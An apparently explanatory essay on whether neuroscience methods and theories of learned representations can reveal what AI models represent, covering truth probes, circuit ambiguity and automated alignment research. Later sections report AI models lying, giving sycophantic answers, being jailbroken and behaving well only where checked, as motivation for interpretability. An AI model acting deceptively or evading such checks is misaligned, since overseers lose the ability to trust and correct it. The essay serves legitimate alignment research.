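Neuroscientists can record from an animal's neurons and sometimes damage or stimulate them, so they have more evidence than Tolman or Shepard had. Their experience is therefore a closer guide to what alignment researchers could learn with white-box access. But nobody knows a real brain's mechanisms in advance, so it is hard to check whether a method has found them. Several of the most useful studies avoid this problem by using simulated systems or artificial networks that the researchers already understand.

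### Many circuits with the same rhythm

Lobsters and crabs have a small circuit of neurons that drives part of the stomach. Its cells fire bursts in a repeating sequence called the pyloric rhythm. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* describes a standard model of the circuit, in which three cells suppress one another's activity through seven inhibitory synapses.

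In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, varying the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells. Only about 450,000 versions, or 2 per cent, produced rhythms within the limits measured in real animals. The settings differed widely among these versions, even between some with almost identical rhythms.

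*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports the same result in a newer collection of simulated circuits. The circuits all fire in the same order with similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters range over more than 94 per cent of the allowed values.

Recording every burst in such a circuit would not reveal the strengths of its synapses, just as the outputs of the two-weight networks revealed only the product of their weights. Averaging synapse strengths over several animals could even give values that don't produce the rhythm. If a rhythm requires two strengths to multiply to 9, one animal might have strengths of 1 and 9, and another 9 and 1. The averages would be 5 and 5, which multiply to 25 and would not produce the rhythm.

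Disturbing a circuit can reveal things that observing its rhythm alone does not. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a network of rhythmic cells. The current shifts the timing of the cells' activity, and this shift provides evidence about the connections between them.

### The transistor for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, that reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors they studied. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours.

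Neuroscientists often try to find out what part of a brain does by seeing what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

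The 186 transistors in the second row don't show that any transistor is "for" Donkey Kong, because transistors carry out small steps that any program can use. Suppose that one of them passes on the carry when the processor adds two binary numbers. If Donkey Kong happens to need this carry while starting up and the other two games never do, a fault in the transistor will make only Donkey Kong fail. A fourth game that needed the same carry would fail too, and a slightly different version of Donkey Kong might not.

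The experiment shows that Donkey Kong will not start without this transistor, but it is a mistake to infer from this what the transistor is for and to expect the inference to hold for other games. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake with a language model. If removing a feature stops the model from lying in one test, they might call it a deception feature. But the feature might represent what each person in a conversation knows, which the model also needs in order to explain something clearly.

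Other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show was directly involved in setting that brightness. A probe could read the brightness from transistors that do not control it. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some of which matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The clock and this signal are real parts of the mechanism, but finding them does not explain how the processor carries out an instruction.

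Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains. Brains evolved, their cells are noisy and varied, and their regions may be specialised in ways that make some of these methods work better. However, several of the differences should have made the processor easier to understand, since it has one kind of transistor and no noise, and the data on it were complete.

A stronger criticism is that the experiment was too limited. The simulation covered only the first moments of each game, with nobody playing, and a good neuroscientist would do more experiments before linking a transistor to a particular game. Jonas and Kording largely accept this. They say they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the processor was running, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. They also say a better theory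 would have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. This supports Marr's advice to begin with the problem a system solves. The results count against applying standard analyses to a few complicated tasks, but they do not show that the mechanism cannot be recovered.

### False connections and mistaken models

When researchers cannot trace the connections between neurons, they often try to infer them from recorded activity. *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020) shows that in circuits whose neurons strongly influence one another through loops, the inferred connections would be wrong in a consistent direction, even with recordings from every neuron and any amount of data. According to Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020),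 the usual error is to find connections that do not exist, which happens when the statistical model used for the inference does not match how the circuit works.

An invented example with three neurons and no loops shows how a mismatch can do this. Neuron A's activity is equally likely to be below its usual level (−1), at that level (0) or above it (1). The activity of neurons B and C is always the square of A's, so both are at 1 when A is at −1 or 1, and at 0 when A is at 0. B and C are not connected to each other. A researcher who assumes that all influences are linear will find no correlation between A and B or between A and C, because B and C respond equally to a rise and a fall in A. But B and C always match, so the researcher will conclude that one of them drives the other, and more recordings would only make this conclusion look more certain.

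Holding B at 0 would expose the error, because C would not change. For real circuits, Das and Fiete propose a milder intervention, in which the network's activity is briefly suppressed and then recorded while it is still far from its normal state. Unrecorded neurons cause further errors, and *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* finds that these are also worse where the coupling between neurons is stronger.

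Neuroscientists also compare whole models with the brain. They show the same images to an animal and an artificial network, and measure how well the network's activations predict recordings from the animal's brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, asked whether this procedure would identify the right model if it were among the candidates. Networks with very different designs predicted recordings from monkeys almost equally well in three of the four visual areas tested.

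Han and colleagues then replaced the brain with a target network whose design they knew. The candidates were six image classifiers, including one that had the same design as the target but was usually trained from different random weights. For each layer of the target, they sampled 3,000 units and used a linear method to predict the units' activity from each candidate.

The correct design was the best match for most layers, but not for several layers in three of the targets. For example, some layers of ResNet18, which passes information in only one direction, most resembled CORnet-S, which has feedback loops. A neuroscientist with these results would have wrongly concluded that the target contained feedback.

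A second measure, which compares how similarly each network represents the two images in each pair, always ranked the right design first in this test, though sometimes by a small margin. Recording every unit widened the margin, and natural images worked better than textures and noise. But when the exact target was not among the candidates, both measures often failed to distinguish convolutional networks from transformers. For seven layers of one transformer, the second measure showed no significant difference between the two types of network.

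AlexNet, an early image classifier, predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. So even the right model of the brain might not score noticeably higher than the wrong ones. Han and colleagues recommend examining anatomy separately and designing images on which rival models should respond differently.

### Starting from the wiring diagram

Neuroscientists have had more success when they know which neurons connect to which. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of a fruit fly's visual system that detects motion. They used published reconstructions of its connectome, or complete wiring diagram, to build a model with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They did not know the cells' electrical properties or the absolute strength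 of a synapse, but assuming that cells of the same type were alike left only 734 unknown parameters.

They found these numbers by training the model to detect motion in video, without using any recordings from flies. They trained 50 models this way and compared the models' neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies. One test was whether a cell responds more strongly when a light gets brighter or when it gets dimmer. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types where experiments had established the answer. The model that detected motion best was right for 30 of them.

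Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Models with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted responses to brightness well, but not which cells respond to motion in which direction. Trained models that included only the connections between cell types, and not those between individual cells, also predicted poorly.

Even together, the wiring and the task did not always determine the mechanism. In real flies, a type of cell called T4c responds to bright edges moving upwards. The 50 models fell into three groups:

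| What T4c responds to in the model | Average error at detecting motion |
|---|---|
| Upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No particular direction | 5.357 |

The models in the first two groups differ by less than half a per cent in task performance, but T4c has opposite roles in them. The correct group had the lowest error, which was a hint, but a single measurement of T4c in a living fly was much more decisive because it ruled out the other two groups. The remaining models were also right about two other types of cell that feed into T4c.

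Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the fly's sparse wiring made this easier, since fewer connections leave fewer ways to do the task. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. The median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when the networks had 10 per cent of the possible connections, but fell to 0.38 when they had 80 per cent. When the researchers also had rough estimates of the connections' strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at any density.

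Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, found that the number of neurons someone must record to resolve what the wiring leaves uncertain depends on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains, rather than on how many neurons it has. If the activity of 10,000 neurons consisted of different mixtures of 20 patterns, for instance, the number to record would depend on the 20. A fuller account, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, describes the method, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" that has the same wiring but different cell properties. The wiring alone often leaves several patterns of activity possible. Recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity, but the same recordings are not enough without the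 connectome.

### Whether complete access is enough

Researchers with white-box access to an artificial network have all of this information from the start, so they do not have to infer the wiring or risk being misled by unrecorded neurons. But Jonas and Kording had equally good access to their processor. Researchers can know all the parts and their activity without knowing which algorithm the parts carry out.

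*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual standards of interpretability research give only one answer to this question. The study used networks so small that a computer could check a very large number of possible explanations. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

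Interpretability researchers look for such an algorithm in two main ways. Some look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs without the rest, and then work out what each of its neurons computes. Others propose an algorithm and then use interventions to test which activations correspond to its steps, as Huang and colleagues did for prices. Méloux and colleagues counted only explanations that passed these tests perfectly.

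| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations for the XOR network | 45,543 | 159 |
| Median number in networks with two neurons per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median number with five neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |
| Networks with exactly one explanation | None | Under 2% |

The first figure comes from 85 circuits, averaging about 536 interpretations each. The 159 come from testing just two algorithms, both of which passed. The last three rows come from a larger experiment with various simple logical functions. Its counts for the circuit-first method are underestimates because the researchers had to leave out the larger circuits.

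One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron averages two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 0.5 or 1. The neuron computes whether at least one input is 1 if we count any activation above 0.25 as "on", and whether both are 1 if we count only activations above 0.75. These descriptions do not seem deeply opposed, because each is an incomplete account of the same average. So some of the 45,543 explanations may conflict only because Méloux and colleagues required every neuron to be either on or off.

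The number of circuits is harder to dismiss. A network may contain several circuits that could each do the whole job, just as a building may have two staircases to the top floor, so showing that one circuit works alone does not show that the network relies on it. Such a result shows that the circuit is sufficient, whereas Jonas and Kording's lesions tested whether a part was necessary. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because simplicity did not identify a unique explanation in their experiments.

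These networks are tiny, and a language model might have fewer rival explanations. There is some evidence for this: networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations for each, at least up to four functions. But wider networks had far more. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can count the explanations for a large model, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

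Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues recount a similar argument among interpretability researchers. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway and so give a false picture of how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way still lets researchers predict and control the model.

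That is a good defence as long as the rival explanations agree about everything the researchers want to predict. Any correct explanation of the XOR network gives the same answers for all four combinations of inputs. But suppose two circuits each compute XOR alone, and only the first contains a particular neuron. An explanation based on the first circuit predicts that the network will fail if that neuron is removed, while one based on the second predicts that it will keep working. Removing the neuron would show which is right. As with Han and colleagues' specially designed images, the useful experiment is one where the rival explanations predict different results. With an artificial network, researchers can nearly always run such an experiment, provided they have thought of both explanations.

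## What a theory of learned representations would have to add

A theory of learned representations could suggest explanations to test, by predicting what a network will come to represent when engineers train it in a certain way. To be useful for alignment, it would have to do five things:

1. State when a pattern of activations represents something, and when it represents it wrongly.
2. Predict from the data, the architecture and the training method which representations will form.
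3. Specify what will be the same in every network trained this way.
4. Connect the representations to behaviour on new inputs and after further training.
5. Cover concepts such as goals and beliefs, as well as simpler ones such as edges or categories.

### When a state represents something

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that a representation must carry information that later computation uses and must also be capable of being wrong. *Use and usability* (2026) shows why the second requirement matters, using the example of someone who puts on prism glasses and reaches to the left for an object on the right. Their visual system carries as much information about the object's position as before, so the amount of information cannot explain the mistake. To explain it, we have to say that the visual system represents the object as being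 where it is not.

Harding proposes a test for each condition. To check for information, researchers train a probe. To check for use, they change the activations so that probes become uncertain about one property but give the same results for all others. They then see whether the model's output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent after "the man with the children". If it uses a representation of the subject as singular, removing this information should bring both probabilities closer to 50 per cent. If the model switches to "was" instead, the researchers have probably changed something else.

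The test for misrepresentation checks whether correcting a suspected misrepresentation makes the model's mistake less likely. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

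*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the condition that a theory must allow for misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Alignment researchers have a particular reason to keep the condition. An AI that wrongly tells its users a diamond is safe may be lying, or may itself represent the diamond as safe, and researchers cannot describe that difference without a concept of misrepresentation.

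*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for a representation to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. It does not list misrepresentation separately, because anything that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly. The table applies both sets of conditions to a supposed "truth direction" in a model's activations.

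| Condition | Proposed by | What the direction would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Information, or accuracy | Both | Separate true from false statements on subjects the model should know about |
| Use | Both | Change the model's outputs, when researchers move activations along it, as a change of belief would |
| Misrepresentation | Harding | Correct a mistaken answer when researchers correct the activations |
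| Coherence | Herrmann and Levinstein | Give a statement and its negation opposite values, and a rephrasing the same value |
| Uniformity | Herrmann and Levinstein | Work for geography, arithmetic and other subjects alike |

### A truth probe put to the test

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a direction in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They recorded activations at the end of simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and took

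θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

where μ(true) is the average activation vector for true statements and μ(false) the average for false ones. The probe classifies a new statement by how far its activations lie along θ.

In the two larger models, a probe trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish words. The probe was also detecting more than how likely the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of statements where truth and likelihood conflict.

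The evidence for coherence is weaker. In the model with 13 billion weights, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations pointed opposite ways in early layers, were then at right angles, and aligned only in later layers. An earlier probe from other researchers did much worse, and Herrmann and Levinstein report that its accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added sentences containing "not".

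To test whether the model uses the direction θ, Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones, then had the model judge each statement. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model judged false statements true as confidently as it normally judges true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-weight model, a direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements pass as true and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction from logistic regression, with similar accuracy, scored only 0.33 and 0.52. So two probes can detect a property about equally well even when only one finds a direction that strongly affects the output.

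However, a direction based on likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54. The test statements were about Spanish words, where truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95, so the model may have been partly using likelihood. Harding's test for misrepresentation would need another experiment, in which researchers find a fact the model gets wrong and check whether moving its activations along θ corrects the answer.

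Later work found problems with uniformity. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on a newer Llama model with five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others, but had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, so a general direction exists. But moving activations along this direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while moving them along directions specific to one subject made it more confident in correct ones. The model therefore does not seem to use the most uniform direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions also vary with the layer,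 the type of task and the instructions in the prompt.

Researchers also need a way to decide what a belief probe should find. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant character consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and checks this by asking each question five times. This is sensible for facts that models state freely, but it gives no standard for a belief that a model never expresses. The criteria for belief therefore still depend partly on behaviour.

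### Which representations form

These conditions help researchers judge a representation they have found, but do not predict which representations training will produce. The clearest predictions are about deep linear networks, which Braun and colleagues studied. Simon and colleagues trace these predictions to 2014 work by Andrew Saxe and colleagues. In 2019 Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli used the same mathematics to model how children learn categories.

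The theory starts from the correlations between a network's inputs and the outputs it should give. These can always be split into modes, each of which pairs one pattern of inputs with one pattern of outputs and has a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the learning steps are tiny, and the starting weights are small and suitably aligned, a network with two layers learns each mode separately:

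da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Here a is how much of the mode the network has learned, and t is training time in convenient units. Each layer's weights grow at a rate proportional to the other layer's weights, so learning is very slow while a is small. Learning then speeds up before levelling off as a approaches s, and the network finishes learning stronger modes first.

Suppose that a network learns six properties of a canary and a salmon. Both animals breathe, eat, grow and move, but only the canary flies and only the salmon swims. The correct output is 1 for each property an animal has and 0 for each it lacks. One mode covers what the animals share and has a strength of 3. The other covers how they differ and has a strength of 1. If both start at a = 0.001, the equation gives:

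| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 4 | Time 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mode learned (out of 3) | 0.36 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Difference mode learned (out of 1) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Output for "the canary breathes" | 0.12 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Output for "the canary flies" | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Output for "the canary swims" | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Cosine similarity of the two hidden vectors | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

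At time 2 the network has almost finished learning what the animals have in common, but it predicts that the canary is nearly as likely to swim as to fly. Its hidden vectors for the two animals point in almost the same direction, and they separate only as the network learns the difference. The theory predicts both the outputs and the hidden geometry from the data alone. It cannot fully explain real networks, since a linear network cannot compute XOR, but Simon and colleagues note that nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions first.

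Sometimes training hardly changes a network's hidden representations. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to copy one with three hidden units. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy. Lazy training is much easier to analyse, so the most complete theory of a network's outputs can apply in the very case where the network learns no new features.

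Two regularities describe networks after richer training. The first is neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020. Late in the training of an image classifier, the last hidden vectors for each class cluster tightly around their average, and these averages spread out as evenly as possible. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle. Theorists have since shown that this arrangement minimises the usual classification loss combined with a small penalty on large weights. But the arrangement is the same whatever the classes are, so the average for trucks ends up as far from the average for cars as from the average for horses. Neural collapse therefore predicts the shape of the last layer very precisely, but not what the network has learned about trucks.

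The second regularity, the neural feature ansatz, is about the first layer:

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ]

W₁ is the first layer's matrix of weights, and the raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The gradient ∇f(x) measures how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. E is an average over the data, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula means that the first layer gives most weight to the combinations of inputs that affect the output most.

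The right-hand side depends only on the network's behaviour, so the formula predicts which of many equivalent first layers training will find. In the cat and truck example, both networks left every input unchanged, so the right-hand side is a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The original network's first layer gives this matrix, but the changed network's gives rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), so the formula rules out the changed layer.

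Simon and colleagues call the ansatz heuristic and inexact. For the canary network, it predicts that the first layer will emphasise the shared mode nine times as much as the difference, but the ratio after training is three to one. The ansatz still identifies both modes correctly.

### Belief states in small transformers

Adam Shai and colleagues made the most impressive prediction about transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained small transformers on sequences from processes with hidden states. An ideal predictor of such a sequence must track how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. With three hidden states, these probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle, and for one of the processes the points for all possible sequences form an intricate fractal. They could calculate this fractal before looking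 inside the network. They then found a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle that reproduced the fractal.

A model's activations can contain more information than it needs to predict the next symbol. For example, suppose a process produces two random bits and then their XOR. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but an ideal predictor must remember it to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found distinctions of this kind, which don't affect the next-symbol prediction, in a transformer's activations, spread across several layers. This is informative because the transformer could in principle have looked back at earlier symbols when it needed them.

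This result connects data to representation in the way alignment researchers would want, and it even concerns something like beliefs. But the researchers designed the processes themselves. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text, so it is much harder to calculate what a large language model should represent.

### What different networks have in common

A prediction about representations is more useful if it holds for every network trained in the same way. For linear networks, a conservation law helps make such predictions possible. When the learning steps are tiny, training a two-weight network leaves w₁² − w₂² unchanged, so if both weights start near zero, they end up nearly equal in size, as in the balanced network. Simon and colleagues describe similar laws for larger linear networks and some nonlinear ones, though ordinary training takes larger steps and breaks these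 laws slightly.

The best-known claim about the representations of large models is that they converge. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that as models improve, they increasingly agree on which inputs are alike, even if some learn from images and others from text. They suggested that this is because all the models learn about the same world. One way to measure agreement is to compare nearest neighbours. If an image model places a photograph of a dog closest to photographs of a wolf and a fox, and a language model places the dog's caption closest to the captions for the wolf and a cat, the models agree on one neighbour out of two.

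Whether models' representations appear to converge depends on how similarity is measured. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that common similarity scores rise with model size even when there is no real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence disappeared on measures that compare the overall arrangement of inputs, but agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained. Large models may therefore all place dogs near wolves but differ in how they arrange dogs, ships and legal arguments relative to one another.

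Even full convergence would help us less in understanding models' goals than in understanding their knowledge. If models converge because they learn about the same world, we have reason to expect similar world models, but not necessarily similar goals. The three maze agents, for example, pursued different goals in the same maze.

### From the loss to internal structure

Singular learning theory tries to connect training data with internal structure by studying the geometry of the loss. Its measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient λ, comes from counting nearby solutions. Take all the weight settings around a solution whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to

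ε^λ

Suppose again that a network has two weights that must multiply to 1, with the squared error as its loss. The perfect solutions form a curve. Around part of that curve, the region where the loss is below ε is a thin strip with an area proportional to √ε, so the exponent λ is ½. If the task instead fixed both weights separately, the region would be a disc with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the strip's area by a factor of 10 and the disc's by a factor of 100.

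*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) explains that, for an idealised Bayesian learner with n training examples, the extra error on fresh data from the same source is about λ/n, so it depends on λ rather than on the number of weights. λ also reflects how the network computes. For example, if a ReLU unit always receives a negative sum, it always outputs zero, and its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the loss. Unused parts of the network therefore affect the geometry of the loss.

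Researchers can learn more by asking how a network responds to small changes in its data. They give some examples slightly more weight and calculate

χ = d E[φ] / dh

where h is the amount of extra weight, φ is some measurable property of the model, and E is an average over weight settings near the trained one. The result, χ, is called a susceptibility. If φ is how much the loss rises when researchers disturb one attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens), the susceptibilities show which heads respond to which examples. Hoogland reports that one of the main patterns in such a table separated the heads involved in induction from the rest, and linked them to text containing repeated sequences.

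This comes close to a theory that links data to structure and structure to behaviour. But a derivative describes the effect of small changes in the data, and moving the coin or painting the doors blue is a large change. Hoogland hopes that adding more terms to the approximation will be enough to handle large changes.

A simpler theory can predict the effect of further training if the weights change very little. It uses a quantity called the neural tangent kernel:

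K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

The gradients here are with respect to the weights. The larger K is, the more a training step on input x changes the output for x′. For the two-weight networks, with both inputs equal to 1, K is w₁² + w₂², the quantity that determined how they responded to one more step. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to this simple case. If so, researchers could predict some effects of fine-tuning from gradients, without knowing what any activation represents.

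More extensive training can rearrange the representations themselves. Ying and colleagues compared a Llama model with 70 billion weights before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original model and 0.62 in the chatbot. Ying and colleagues had to train probes on both versions to discover this change, which a useful theory would have predicted.

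### Reaching goals

Only some of the conditions for belief apply to goals. A goal is neither true nor false, so it cannot misrepresent anything, and researchers cannot use accuracy to find one. The use and uniformity conditions still apply. Altering a goal should change where the agent goes without changing its map of the maze.

Theories of training can already predict which cues a simple network will rely on, if someone supplies the cues. Suppose a linear network learns to give the red door in a maze a score of 1. The network has one input for redness and one for door shape, and the red door measures 2 on redness and 1 on shape. Many pairs of weights would give the right score, but training from very small weights increases each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights end up at about 0.4 and 0.2. The network then gives a red wall a score of 0.8 and a blue door a score of 0.2. An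 agent that went to the square with the highest score would choose the wall, much as Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem.

This prediction about behaviour on new inputs comes from the training data. However, it depends on someone having already labelled the inputs "redness" and "shape". The score also doesn't identify an agent's goal, since the agent whose hidden goal is to reach the corner could compute the same score.

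The table compares the results with the five requirements. The only entries in the last column concern beliefs. By examining trained models, researchers have found persona features that affect a model's character, but none of these theories predicted them.

| Result | Says when a state represents something | Predicts which representations form | Says what is unique | Connects to new inputs or further training | Reaches goals or beliefs |
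|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of Harding and of Herrmann and Levinstein | Yes | No | No | No | Beliefs |
| Truth probes | Partly | No | No | Partly: they work on many new subjects but not on sycophantic lies | Beliefs about simple facts |
| Deep linear networks | No | Yes | Yes, up to rotation | Partly | No |
| Neural collapse | No | Last layer only | Yes, for the last layer | No | No |
| Neural feature ansatz | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
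| Belief-state geometry | Partly | Yes, for known processes | Partly | No | Beliefs about the process |
| Convergence between models | No | No | Depends on the measure | No | No |
| Singular learning theory | No | Partly | No | Small changes in the data | No |
| Neural tangent kernel | No | No | No | Small changes in the weights | No |

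## Where alignment research should put its effort

No current theory can predict which goals a large model will acquire, but laboratories already train and release these models. Alignment researchers therefore have to decide how much effort to put into long-term theory, and whether that theory should predict behaviour directly from training or explain what models represent.

### Progress that a benchmark can measure

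People who work on behaviour can quickly test whether a method works. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used this fast feedback to hand the work to AI agents. Each agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open-weight model, and used the resulting score to choose its next method. Five agents worked in parallel on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. The ten failures included sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

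A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, so going from 40 to 70 per cent scored 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, while one that closed 30 per cent on all three would score 0.3. Using several benchmarks mattered because agents that optimised only one did not find improvements that generalised.

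For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a method for the same benchmarks. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, which could keep the best of about 150 attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

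In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised that version's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent with only about 2,400 examples. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

The agents needed a benchmark to optimise, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, they could not work on failures that were unknown or too rare for anyone to have built one. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The methods were judged by the model's behaviour, but they could use its internals. Against jailbreaks, for example, the agents combined ordinary fine-tuning with edits to a direction in the model's activations that controls refusal.

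### Whether a short explanation can be good enough

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that mechanistic interpretability has achieved almost nothing in more than a decade. One of their examples is the saliency map, which is supposed to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that performed one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. They also cite sparse autoencoders, which were less accurate than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

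They also think the aim is unrealistic. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. An explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a serious problem, but it applies equally to behavioural theories, because a law about outputs that fits into a paragraph will also leave out unusual cases. A short explanation can still be enough for a narrow question. For example, "It always loses the carry" predicts every mistake of the faulty adding machine described earlier, without explaining anything else about it. Nobody knows whether the dangerous failures of large models have explanations this simple.

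Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise the attempt to understand a model by building up from its neurons and circuits, but they do not recommend relying on behaviour alone. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons, such as persona vectors and truth directions, and alters them to make a model more honest, for instance, or harder to attack.

### Failures that tests do not reach

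The main reason to study a model's internals is that it might behave well only where people can check. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025), who runs Anthropic, compares looking for deceit through conversation to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may reveal something, but nobody should rely on it. He wants a kind of brain scan for AI that would detect tendencies to lie or seek power, and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit.

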